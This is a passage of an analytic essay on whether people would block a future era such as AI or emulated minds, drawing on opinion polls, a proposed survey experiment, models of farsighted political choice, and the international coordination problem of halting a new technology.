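Public support for gene editing depends on its purpose. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent of Americans said that changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth was appropriate, but only 19 per cent said the same of making the baby more intelligent. Most Americans therefore accepted part of genetic engineering, although Hanson cites it as a future that the public saw clearly and rejected. Many people would presumably like to accept some parts of the next era and refuse others, as the farmers would have liked the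 medicine without the impiety.

### Fear of death, lost jobs or changed values

Fear of extinction can't account for all the support for a pause. In the YouGov figures that Hanson quotes, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 69 per cent supported a pause. If both figures describe the same public, at least 23 per cent supported a pause without being much concerned about extinction.

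Their reasons could have been ordinary. In the LessWrong author's polls, the most common worry about AI was misinformation and deepfakes, at 70 per cent, followed by fraud and cybercrime at 66 per cent. Losing control of AI worried 57 per cent, and job losses and lower wages worried 56 per cent. None of the reported worries was that later generations, or machines, will have different values. Loss of control comes closest, but a person who chose it may have feared either being killed or living in a world run by someone else's standards.

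AIMS offers a slightly better clue. More people supported a ban on sentient AI than a ban on AI smarter than humans, even though having feelings doesn't obviously make a machine more dangerous or better at taking jobs. Some of them may find a new kind of mind disturbing in itself. Others may want to protect the machines. Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, also found that people were somewhat concerned about the potential suffering of language models. Wanting to spare AIs from suffering is a moral reason for a ban, but not an objection to the values AIs might have.

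Some of the opposition extends to enhanced humans. In 2021, 63 per cent of AIMS respondents supported a ban on humans enhanced with AI, slightly more than supported a ban on sentient AI. People would have less reason to ban changes to humans if they objected only to machines replacing them, so the wider public may be more suspicious of altered human descendants than Hanson's followers are. But respondents to the LessWrong author's poll were much friendlier to "cognitive enhancement for all", which doesn't mention AI, so the mention of AI may have affected the AIMS result a lot.

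That author's question about work gives the clearest sign that people might reject a comfortable future. He asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still enjoy a high quality of life while robots did the rest. A quarter of respondents were opposed. He suspected that the robots had reminded people of losing their jobs, so he ran a version where goods appeared by magic and were taken from no one. Opposition rose to 34 per cent. In a third version, everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, and 19 per cent were opposed.

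Money worries can't easily explain these answers, because people in the scenarios live well. Several readers of the post suggested that many people get meaning from doing work that others need. If so, these respondents were defending a way of life, as a forager offered a full granary might have done. Other readers thought people distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true, or answer "no" to whatever they consider impossible. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, and the jump from 19 to 34 per cent shows how much the wording matters.

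Asking people for their reasons may not help either. Those who didn't want to live forever often mentioned overpopulation and inequality, but their answers barely changed in a later version of the survey where both problems had been solved. Their stated reasons may not have been their real ones. Or the answers may have stayed much the same because the question was only about their own choice, which would hardly affect overpopulation. To find out which reasons matter, a researcher has to vary the scenario and see whether the answers change.

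### How much change people expect

People can object to a later era's values only if they expect those values to differ from their own. The best-known research on this concerns changes within a single life. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change in the next one. The researchers compared the predictions of people at one age with the reports of people ten years older. The two should roughly match if people foresee their own changes accurately, but young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot and would change relatively little from then on.

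This belief also affected how much they were willing to pay. On average, participants said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others, asked about their favourite band from ten years ago, said they would pay only $80 to see it now.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the comparison relies on people's memories of who they were. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions about future change could still be right. A better study would record people's predictions, wait ten years and measure the same people again. Quoidbach and colleagues did compare their personality results with a panel that had tested the same Americans about a decade apart, but they had no equivalent check for values, which matter most here.

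The study also can't establish that people underestimate how different their descendants will be. In SciTechDaily's account of the research, the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven notes that people who think they have finished changing don't think the same of others, so they may still expect later generations to change. Many people in Hanson's audiences tell him that the future couldn't possibly change as much as the past has, but nobody has measured how common that belief is.

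Research on opinions comes closer. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton ran six studies asking people how others' views would change on subjects ranging from politics and science to entertainment. People tended to expect that others would come to agree with them. The tendency was strongest for views they regarded as objectively right, which is how many people regard their moral views. A farmer with this tendency might imagine that people in the next era would be richer than he was and more obedient to their fathers. He would have no reason to block the era he imagined, even though the real one would be quite different.

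Other research shows that people take a much more pessimistic view of moral change. *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, drew on surveys with more than 12 million responses. It found that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining, and had believed so for at least 70 years. They thought that individuals became less moral with age and that younger generations were less moral than older ones. But when surveys asked how people were behaving at the time, the answers stayed about the same over the decades. If morality had really been declining, those answers should have got worse.

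People can believe that morals are getting worse and still expect everyone to come round to their views, because the two beliefs are about different things. Mastroianni and Gilbert focused mostly on how decently people treat each other, while Rogers and his colleagues asked about opinions and tastes. A man can think that his neighbours are ruder than their parents were and also expect them to vote his way eventually. He might complain about the young and still not foresee an era whose people disagree with him about marriage or rank.

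Pessimism is common in polls about the more distant future too. *Australians are pessimistic about longterm future* reports a poll of 1,050 people about life 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years from now. At every distance, more people expected life to be worse for humanity than better. For 10,000 years ahead, 35 per cent said worse, 20 per cent said better and 45 per cent were unsure. In the LessWrong author's polls, only 14 per cent of Americans thought society was moving in a positive direction. These respondents are more pessimistic than the vaguely cheerful audiences Hanson describes, perhaps because people who go to talks about the future tend to like the subject.

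Some of this gloom is about the present. ANU's *Political and policy attitudes in an age of pessimism* (2026) describes a survey of 3,662 Australian adults in March 2026, during a war that had closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted oil prices. Average life satisfaction was the lowest in the series, and optimism about the future had largely gone. It isn't obvious how such people would vote on a new era. Some would expect it to make things worse, while others might welcome almost any change from the present.

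### What happens when people see the future more clearly

Hanson suggests that past changes went unblocked because people did not foresee them. If so, a vivid forecast could give people a chance to block the next era, and it might also make them like the future less.

The LessWrong author's polls show how large the first effect could be. In mid-2025, only 25 per cent of respondents thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and about six months later 35 per cent did. Yet 75 per cent thought building superintelligent AI was a bad idea, which means many people opposed something they didn't believe could happen.

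If the figures of 35 and 75 per cent describe the same public, between 10 and 35 per cent of people both believe in superhuman AI and oppose building it. If belief rose to 90 per cent and opposition stayed at 75, that share would be between 65 and 75 per cent. The group would grow from a minority to a clear majority without anyone changing their mind about whether to build it.

This calculation assumes that people who come to believe in superhuman AI keep their earlier opinion about building it. But taking it seriously may make them more frightened, or may lead them to notice the medical benefits. The polls can't settle this, because the author repeated the question about possibility but reported only one result for the question about building it. The figure for belief also depends on how the question is worded. Sentience Institute found in 2023 that Americans expected advanced AI soon and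 thought future AIs would be more intelligent than humans, which is hard to reconcile with only a quarter of Americans believing in superhuman AI two years later.

In *Regulating Infinity*, Hanson predicts that as people learn how strange the future could be, many will want regulation to prevent value change itself. He expects conflict between generations to grow because faster economic change will probably make values change faster, and because longer lives will make more generations overlap. If the two-thirds of Americans who would like to live forever did so, they would spend centuries among people whose values they had never shared, and would see the changes without needing a forecast.

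The end-of-history illusion could in one respect strengthen the wish to block the next era. People who think their present values are final may go to great lengths to preserve them, much as they would overpay for the concert. A generation that blocked the next era just before its own values changed would have protected a way of life it no longer wanted. Whether whole societies behave like this is unknown, and Van Boven's point about other people is a reason for caution.

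### A survey that would separate the motives

Researchers could test this directly by describing a future era to people and asking them to vote on it. Each respondent would read one description, and a computer would randomly choose between two versions of each main feature of the era.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Who lives in the next era | Biological humans | AIs |
| Safety of people now alive | They live out their natural lives | Many die early |
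| Their incomes | Secure | Many lose their jobs and savings |
| Values of the next era | Much like the respondent's | Strongly opposed to the respondent's |
| Amount of detail | A few sentences | A page about an ordinary day |

Every description would say that the people or AIs of the next era live long and happy lives, because respondents might otherwise assume that those with strange values were miserable. The opposed values should also be ones that respondents would mind, so researchers could first ask what each respondent thinks about marriage, rank, religion and freedom, and then describe an era that rejects those views.

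Respondents could choose to let the era come, delay it, allow it only under certain conditions, or prevent it for good. These options would distinguish people who would block the era from those who would only delay it. The survey should tell respondents that a vote to prevent the era would succeed, and list what they would give up, including any cures the era would bring. Without that list, the survey would measure only whether people dislike the next era, and wouldn't test the claim that they would stop it.

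Five features with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 descriptions. With 3,200 respondents, each description would have about 100 readers, but every feature would still divide the whole sample into halves of 1,600. For any one feature, the effect on votes to prevent the era is

effect = share voting to prevent in one half − share voting to prevent in the other half.

The margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. To also test whether values matter when nobody dies, researchers could take just the 1,600 people who read that everyone lives out their natural life and compare those who read about familiar values with those who read about opposed ones. The margin of error for that comparison would be about 5 points.

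If opposed values raised the vote to prevent an era by 30 points even when people now alive kept their lives and incomes, many respondents would be willing to block an era because of its values. If the gap nearly vanished when lives and incomes were safe, the opposition in existing polls would probably have more to do with death and job loss. Comparing votes on humans and AIs described as having the same values would test Hanson's idea of partiality. Varying the amount of detail would test his observation that audiences turn against the future when they see it clearly.

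Respondents would have to take the scenario seriously. To check this, researchers could ask them afterwards what the description had said about safety and incomes, and how likely they thought such an era was. They could also include an easy hypothetical question on another subject, to find people who reject any scenario they think impossible. Researchers could provide the check on memory that Jarrett wanted by asking the same respondents to predict what their values would be in ten years, then interviewing them again ten years later.

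Such a survey would still reach only people in the present era. To learn more about the farmers' vote, researchers could ask people who still live mainly by subsistence farming a similar question about industrial life. Many of them have relatives in cities and have seen hospitals and phones, so they would know far more about industry than medieval farmers did. Their answers would therefore be poor evidence of what farmers foresaw before industrialization, but fairly good evidence of what those farmers would have wanted if they had been informed.

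## How deciders who look ahead choose between change and standing still

A vote on the next era is also a vote on who will decide about the era after it. Farmers who accepted industry would leave later decisions to industrial people, who might want something that farmers would hate. Farmers could therefore like everything about industry and still have a reason to refuse it. In the imagined votes on farming, industry and ems, voters could not consider this reason because each group heard only about the next era.

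### A model in which each change alters who decides next

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, sets out a general model of the same problem in constitutions. In one example, an elite holds power in an absolute monarchy, but both the elite and the middle class would do better under a constitutional monarchy. However, a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to bring in democracy, which suits the middle class best and the elite worst. If the elite cares enough about the future, it therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

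In the general model, a society is always in one of a finite number of states. A state could be a constitution or a list of a club's members. It determines how well off each person is and which groups are strong enough to make a decision. In each period, such a group can keep the present state or replace it with another, which then determines who can decide next.

Write y ≻ₓ x if some group with the power to decide in state x prefers y to x. Write φ(x) for the state in which a society that starts in x finally settles. A state is stable if people who are in it never leave, so that φ(x) = x. When people are patient enough, the main result is:

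x is stable if and only if no other stable state y satisfies y ≻ₓ x.

People in power leave state x only if they can end up in a better state that will last. If there are several such states, they settle on one that no deciding group in x would exchange for another of them.

The result looks circular, since whether one state is stable depends on whether others are. Acemoglu and his colleagues avoid this by working backwards from a state that nobody with power there wants to leave. This works only if preferences don't form a cycle, in which the rulers of A prefer B, the rulers of B prefer C and the rulers of C prefer A. The model also assumes that any two groups able to decide share at least one member, so two opposed groups can't both get their way.

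A state may therefore be stable only because the alternatives are unstable. In the example, the elite keep the absolute monarchy because a constitutional monarchy would not last. If something made the constitutional monarchy permanent, they would switch to it at once.

Whether people change a rule can depend on how far ahead they look. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) first considers voters who look one step ahead, for whom a voting rule is self-maintaining if no coalition prefers another rule. It then considers voters who realise that switching to a better rule may lead to a third rule that is worse than the one they have. These voters may keep a rule that the first group would replace.

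Knowing where a society could rest is also not enough to know whether it would get there. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), whose main application is countries linking their carbon markets, makes this criticism of older work on farsighted stability. In that work, a state is stable if no coalition can start a chain of moves that ends in a state all the coalition's members prefer. Such definitions don't include a discount factor, probabilities or a path. The 2012 model does better on the path, because φ gives an end point for every starting point.

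### An example with four eras

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin did not write about eras. The following example extends their reasoning to eras, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose there are four possible eras, numbered 0 to 3. People can move forward one era at a time and can't go back. In each era, one group decides for everyone. It rates its own era at 1, the next at 2, the one after that at 0, and the one three eras ahead at −1. So each group would like a little change but not a lot.

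| Who is rating | Era 0 | Era 1 | Era 2 | Era 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders in era 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Deciders in era 1 | | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Deciders in era 2 | | | 1 | 2 |
| Deciders in era 3 | | | | 1 |

Suppose also that they are all patient, farsighted deciders, meaning that they judge a change by where it finally leads. Their choices are easiest to work out from the end:

- Era 3 is the last, so its people stay.
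- People in era 2 can stay and get 1, or move to era 3 and get 2. They move.
- People in era 1 would love era 2, but they know it leads to era 3, which they rate at 0. They get 1 by staying, so they refuse to move.
- People in era 0 know that era 1 will refuse to go further. They can have era 1 for good, which they rate at 2, so they move.

History therefore goes from era 0 to era 1 and stops. The people of era 1 block era 2, even though they would have enjoyed it, and the people of era 0 can safely accept change because they know their successors will block further change. Eras 1 and 3 are both stable, and which one a society reaches depends on where it starts. A society that began in era 2 would go on to era 3.

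Suppose we add an era 4, with ratings that follow the same pattern. Era 4 is the last, so era 3 moves to it. Era 2 refuses to move, because it would end up in era 4. Era 1 now moves to era 2, because it can stay there. But era 0 rates era 2 at 0, so it refuses to move. Adding era 4 therefore prevents any change from era 0, although era 4 would never have arrived even if era 0 had moved.

In this example, an era is stable whenever the number of eras after it is even. Nobody knows how many eras are possible, so we can't use the example to forecast where history will stop. It shows that people can block an era they like, and that people's willingness to move to the next era may depend on the people in that era refusing to change further.

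The result is much simpler if people dislike every later era. Suppose each era's deciders rate their own era at 1 and all later ones at 0. Then era 0's deciders refuse to move, however patient they are and however many eras are possible, and they don't have to reason about what later deciders will do. Hanson's remark that people would have voted against most changes is closer to this case. If people would have voted against every change, and had seen each one coming and been able to stop it, there would have been only one era.

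The imagined votes on past eras seem to fall somewhere in between. Foragers, who would probably have rejected farming on its own merits, fit the simple case. But a farmer who wanted industry's medicine and was horrified by ems would be in the same position as the people of era 1.

### How impatience changes the choice

People who care less about the distant future have less reason to refuse an era they like. Let the discount factor d, between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to a payoff one period from now, compared with the same payoff today. Patient people have a d close to 1.

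Go back to the four eras, and suppose each new era lasts one period before its people can move on. If the people of era 1 stay, they get 1 in every period, which adds up to

1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

If they move, they get 2 for one period and then 0 for ever, which adds up to 2. They move if 2 is greater than 1/(1 − d), or

2(1 − d) > 1,

which is true if d is below one half.

This also affects era 0, whose people were counting on era 1 to refuse. If era 1 is going to move on, era 0 can expect one period at 2, one at 0 and then −1 for ever. It accepts this only if d is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So the outcome doesn't change steadily as people become more patient.

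| Discount factor | What happens from era 0 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.41 | People move through every era to era 3 |
| Between 0.41 and 0.5 | People stay in era 0 |
| Above 0.5 | People move to era 1 and stop |

In the middle row, the decider in era 0 is patient enough to worry about the later eras, but the decider in era 1 is too impatient to stop them. The era 0 decider can't rely on its successor for that, so it chooses to stand still.

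Each period in this calculation lasts as long as the next era, and eras have differed enormously in length, so people with a fixed yearly discount rate can be very impatient about one era and very patient about another. The table shows the yearly rate at which d equals one half. The last row assumes eight doublings at Hanson's conjectured pace of one a month.

| Length of the next era | People refuse it if their yearly discount rate is below |
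|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.007% |
| 300 years | 0.23% |
| 8 months | 183% |

Almost nobody cares enough about the distant future to turn down 10,000 good years because of what would come afterwards. A farmer who expected 300 years of industry, followed by ems, might hesitate to choose industry if he cared about his distant descendants nearly as much as his children. But an era that lasts eight months matters mostly because of what it leads to. If Hanson's forecast is about right, people today who look ahead would have to judge ems largely by what ems would choose next, which nobody knows.

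Patience can also make people accept an era they dislike. Foragers, like industrial people, object to kings, so suppose they rate foraging at 1, farming at 0 and industry at 2. Suppose too that farmers would move on to industry, and industrial people would stop there. Foragers who look only one step ahead refuse farming, but those who look two steps ahead accept it if their discount factor d is above one half, because one bad period leads to a permanently better one. But if farming lasts 10,000 years, they would have to discount the future by less than 0.007 per cent a year to accept it, and hardly any forager would be that patient.

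### Learning too late about a later era

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows from the start which eras are possible. In an earlier paper, *Political model of social evolution*, the same three economists, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2011), drop a similar assumption and let chance determine which social arrangements are available at any time. A shock can then unsettle a previously stable arrangement, and where a society ends up depends on the timing and order of such events. The economists suggest that how far a country democratizes may depend on how early people learn which reforms will be feasible later.

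In the four-era example, people in era 0 know about eras 1, 2 and 3, and they move to era 1, confident that it will be the last move. Then somebody in era 1 discovers that an era 4 is possible. People in era 1 now expect that era 2 would stay as it is, because its people would be afraid of ending up in era 4. So they move to era 2, which the people of era 0 rated below their own era. If the people of era 0 had known about era 4, they would not have moved.

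Change can continue indefinitely if the people of each era see exactly three eras ahead. They always choose to move, each time believing that theirs is the last move. If people see only two eras ahead, those in era 0 refuse to move. If they see only the next era, which they like, they always accept it. Seeing further therefore doesn't reliably make people more or less willing to block the next era.

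People who aren't sure whether a further era is possible have to guess. Suppose patient people in era 0 think there is a probability p that someone in era 1 will discover era 4. If that happens they end up with 0, and otherwise with 2, so they move if

2(1 − p) > 1,

or if p is below one half. A forecaster who persuaded them that p was 60 per cent would have stopped history, even if era 4 turned out to be impossible.

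None of this is likely to have influenced the first two transitions, since hardly any forager imagined farming, let alone industry. Looking several eras ahead has become realistic only recently, and only for a few people.

### Rulers who fear losing power

In the examples above, people care about what later eras will be like. They may also have a simpler reason to block change, since they are in charge now and might not be afterwards.

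In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why some societies fail to adopt the best available technology. They find few cases where people who would lose money from a major economic change managed to stop it, although resistance from such people is a common explanation. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, tried and failed. A group strong enough to block an invention could presumably also let it in and tax the profits instead.

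Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that economic losers without power can't block a new technology, and that groups whose power is secure have no need to. That leaves groups that have power and expect to lose it if the technology is adopted, whom they call political losers.

In their model, a ruler owns a monopoly, and a rival has a better way of making the same product. The ruler can pay a cost C to keep the rival out. The other quantities are:

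- q, the chance that the ruler stays in power after blocking the technology
- s, the chance that the ruler stays in power after allowing it, which is no higher than q
- R, the money a ruler can take from the public
- M, the profit from the ruler's old monopoly
- G, the tax a ruler could collect from the rival's new business.

A ruler who blocks expects qR + M − C, since the monopoly survives even if the ruler falls. A ruler who allows the technology expects s(R + G). Blocking is therefore the better choice if

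(q − s)R + M − sG > C.

If the ruler is completely secure, q and s are both 1 and the first term disappears. The ruler then gains from blocking only if the old profit exceeds the new tax by more than C, which it won't if the new technology is much better. But if the new technology is likely to bring the ruler down, s is small, and the ruler may block it however much wealth it would create for others.

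Acemoglu and Robinson draw their evidence from the landowners who held power across Europe when industry arrived. They argue that industrialization hurt landowners economically everywhere, but that landowners resisted it only where it threatened their power. In Britain, the House of Lords protected them until after 1906, even though the vote was extended in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In Germany, the landed aristocracy, or Junkers, allied with the new industrialists and got protection for their crops. Neither group tried to stop industry, whereas the less secure rulers of Russia and the Habsburg empire resisted even railways.

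This is suggestive, but it rests on four cases, and Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative. They also report that British land rents and prices rose in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that rents didn't fall until the 1870s. British landowners may therefore have tolerated early industry because they were getting richer rather than because they felt safe.

In a later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) look more closely at competition for power. They start from the idea that innovations often erode the advantage rulers have from already being in office. Firmly entrenched rulers can lose some of this advantage with little risk of losing power, while rulers who face strong competition have little of it left to protect. Rulers are most likely to block innovation when competition is moderate, because they still have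 a lot to lose and a real chance of losing it.

The formula from 2000 can produce the same pattern. In another invented example, a ruler owns no monopoly, so M is zero, while R is 10, G is 4 and C is 1.

| Ruler | q | s | Gain from blocking, before its cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | 1 | −4 | Allow |
| Threatened | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 | Block |
| Facing strong competition | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Allow |

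If this theory is right, a vote by the whole population may be a poor guide to whether an era would block the next, because if a lord and his serfs disagreed about the future, only the lord could act on it. The theory also doesn't require any difference in values. A landowner who admired factories might still block them to keep his seat in government, so a blocked technology doesn't prove that anyone disliked the next era's way of life.

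A large enough gain can outweigh a threat to power. With the numbers for the threatened ruler, allowing the technology is the better choice once the chance s reaches 57 per cent. If G were 1,000 instead of 4, s would only need to reach 0.8 per cent. People voting on ems would face roughly this trade between control and wealth. However, the formula values the thousandth unit of money as much as the first. A ruler who is already rich probably wouldn't, so s would have to be much higher.

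According to Acemoglu and Robinson, a deal in which the winners promise to compensate the losers fails because nobody can make the winners keep their promise once they are in power. The people of era 1 have the same problem in the example with four eras. They would gladly move to era 2 if its people could be held to a promise never to move to era 3, but the people of era 2 will want to break that promise as soon as they can. A reliable way to bind later generations would allow the move to era 2 and prevent any further change. It could also lead to value lock-in, if the people of era 1 used it to fix their successors' values as well.

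Rulers may also have better options than simply allowing or blocking change. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, describes a frontier of the ways a society could divide its resources, both with a given technology and by choosing different ones. A ruler who can choose among technologies may find one that brings growth without strengthening rivals, and so steer the next era rather than block it.

### Outside rivals and changing values

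The examples so far assume that one group decides for everyone. If a neighbouring state can start the next era anyway, refusing may achieve nothing and may leave those who refused poorer and weaker.

They also assume that people's values stay the same throughout their era. Era 1's deciders refuse to move because they rate era 3 at 0. If value drift gradually raised that rating above 1, their heirs would move to era 2 and let it lead to era 3, so the block would end without anyone defeating it.

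Suppose the people of era 1 are farsighted and expect their refusal to hold for n periods, after which their heirs will move on. They should still refuse whenever d is above one half, but they gain only a fraction 1 − dⁿ of what a permanent block would give them. If d is 0.9 and the block lasts five periods, they gain 41 per cent as much. If blocking takes a lot of effort or resources, people who expect their heirs to move on may decide that it isn't worthwhile.

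*Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) models a society in which people's payoffs and political power change at random. Institutions change if some group can change them and expects to be better off, after discounting the future. To get clear results, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people and institutions can each be ordered, for instance from left to right, and that people further along in the first order gain more from institutions further along in the second.

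Eras may not fit this assumption. On political hierarchy, Morris's foragers are closer to industrial people than to farmers, so the order of the eras in time doesn't match the order of their values. Someone could order the eras by their respect for rank instead, but then history would move along that line from foragers to farmers and then reverse direction.

In a later survey, *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020) write that most institutions are constantly in flux, although past choices still shape where they go. In their 2012 model, a state is stable if nobody with power wants to leave it, given what they want now. An era that had blocked its successor could therefore be stable in this sense and still last only until its people wanted something else.

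## What it takes to stop every competitor

In the examples above, one group decides for everyone, but the real world has about two hundred states, each controlling only its own territory. Suppose they all dislike the next era, but one enters it anyway. If the new way of life makes that state much richer or more populous, it may conquer the states that refused, or outgrow them as farmers outgrew foragers. Every state then has a reason to enter first, even though they would all prefer that none did.

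The time the others have to react depends on how much faster the new era grows. Suppose a group with 1 per cent of the world's people or output adopts the new way of life and grows at Hanson's rate for that era, while everyone else continues at the old rate. The group outweighs all the rest combined after

t = log₂(99) / (1/new doubling time − 1/old doubling time).

| Adopters | Time until they outweigh everyone else |
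|---|---|
| Farmers among foragers | about 6,700 years |
| An industrial country among farming ones | about 135 years |
| An em economy among industrial ones | less than 7 months |

These figures assume that nobody copies the leader. In reality, others copied Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Foragers had no means of organising a refusal, even over thousands of years. People today have telephones and treaties, but they might have only months to organise one.

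Economists call this a collective action problem. Guive Assadi explains it with a shared pasture in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. If one of a hundred herders takes twice his share of the grass, he gets all the benefit and bears about a hundredth of the loss. When everyone reasons this way, the grass runs out.

Competition today often seems gentler than this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive, yet no one has conquered them for it. He argues that people can make such choices because incomes are far above subsistence, and that this may end if population growth catches up with economic growth. He also argues that technology now changes too fast for competition to make the practices best suited to any one level of it dominant, but that this might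 happen if technological change slowed. Both arguments concern the very long run. The stronger reason to expect trouble soon is the gap in growth rates, since a country can survive expensive electricity more easily than a neighbour whose economy doubles every month.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could remove the competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination between independent states, or a defensive advantage strong enough for a community to ignore its competitors and survive. He thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without at least one of them. Each would make it possible for people to choose their future, though none guarantees that they will.

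### World government

A world government, in the sense used here, could impose its rules by force on all of human civilisation, including any settlements in space. It could ban ems much as a country bans dumping waste in rivers. It could also assign property in space so that the groups most willing to sacrifice everything else for expansion didn't own most of it.

Assadi finds the historical trend ambiguous. People have lived in ever larger units, from bands to farming towns to empires to a world economy with one or a few superpowers, and a single world government could be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world.

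States might form a world government voluntarily by gradually handing over power. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi mentions the United States, which peacefully replaced the weak Articles of Confederation with a stronger constitution, though it took a civil war to settle whether its states could leave. Today's global bodies are weaker still. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it finds is trying to build a bomb, but it can't force the country to stop. A new ideology might do more to unite states. Someone in the year 600 asking whether the Persians or the Byzantines would unite the Middle East would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

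The other route is conquest. Assadi suggests that a jump in growth like Britain's could take the United States or China from about 15 per cent of world output to 95 per cent. New weapons could also matter more than wealth. North Korea has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it also has nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul. If only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer its rivals without being much richer.

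Conquest through faster growth would usually come too late to block the next era, because the conqueror would probably be the first country to enter it. The conqueror's government might block the era after that. Blocking the next era would require a world government before any country had taken off, and forming one that early would depend on consent, a new weapon or the stagnation of rival countries.

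A world government might also fail once it existed. Hanson thinks one is likely eventually, but in *Beware Competent World Govt* he argues that present forms of government work less well at larger scales and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. He is more worried about futarchy, his own proposal, in which voters set goals and betting markets pick the policies. If a world futarchy's goal were to preserve itself, he thinks it might be very good at preventing rivals. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he also asks whether a government without competitors would decay as old firms, software and legal systems do. A world government's rulers might also want the next era, and if their power were secure, they could let in ems without risking it, as a secure landowner could let in railways.

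### Coordination without a world government

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that only a state could save a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often do so without a state. Assadi uses her example of Alanya, a fishing community in Turkey, where overfishing was a danger in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that nobody spoiled a neighbour's catch. They drew lots for starting spots, and each day everyone moved to the next one.

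The fishers could enforce the rules without police, because anyone who stayed too long in a good spot would meet the person whose turn it was, who had good reason to object. Villages in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land in similar ways for centuries.

States have sometimes managed this too. CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to a treaty restricting them, though there was no world government to enforce it.

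Both cases were easier than blocking an era would be. In Alanya, the victim of a violation saw it at once, and the violator gained only a few extra fish, which gave him no control over the village. With CFCs, industry could switch to other chemicals, so a country that kept the agreement gave up fairly little. Because the damage depended on total emissions, a few cheats would delay the ozone layer's recovery without preventing it.

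An agreement to block an era can fail if a single party cheats. The reward for cheating may be enormous, and it is greatest when everyone else complies, because the cheat then has no competition. The early work on that era might also happen in a laboratory, where no neighbour would notice it.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

Assadi takes his account of failed bargains from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off if they agreed to its likely result without fighting.

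Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

Private information can prevent the deal. If A has secret weapons and thinks its chance of winning is 80 per cent, it won't accept less than 70. If B also has secrets and thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, it won't accept less than 50. No split of 100 satisfies both. They can't simply tell each other the truth, because each gains by exaggerating. Proof can also be dangerous. The United States might like to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, but the proof could help an enemy find them.

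The other obstacle is that the two sides cannot make binding promises. Suppose they agree that A should get 60 per cent of the territory. That territory would make A stronger, and A might then demand more, so B may prefer to fight now. Businesses solve this problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can reliably force a powerful state to keep its word.

A country close to creating ems would face both obstacles if its rivals offered to pay it to stop. The rivals would need to know how close it was before agreeing on a price, but if they inspected its work to find out, they might also learn how to create ems. The leading country would worry that its rivals would use the pause to catch up and then break the agreement, and the rivals would worry that it would take the money and continue in secret.

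Even these obstacles depend on leaders reasoning well. Assadi suggests that the German, Russian and Austrian leaders of 1914 expected a limited war, and that they might have kept the peace if they had foreseen a total one.

### Technology that could make agreements easier

Better ways of sharing information would help with the first obstacle. Reliable lie detectors, which don't exist yet, could let leaders prove that they meant what they said. Assadi also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might use one to show that it was keeping an agreement without exposing its secrets. Inspectors whom everyone trusted, as most countries trust the Red Cross, could provide some of the same assurance without new technology.

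A lie detector would reveal only what a leader intends now. It wouldn't help much with a block that has to survive changes of leader, so the inability to make binding promises may be the harder problem.

One possible remedy is for each country to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have suggested for climate treaties. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi points to a partial precedent. After the Iranian Revolution, the United States and Iran settled many claims through a joint commission, which paid them from frozen Iranian assets. But a deposit works only if it is worth more to the country than cheating. A country that expected its economy to grow about 4,000-fold in a year, as Hanson's figure for the next era implies, could afford to lose almost any deposit.

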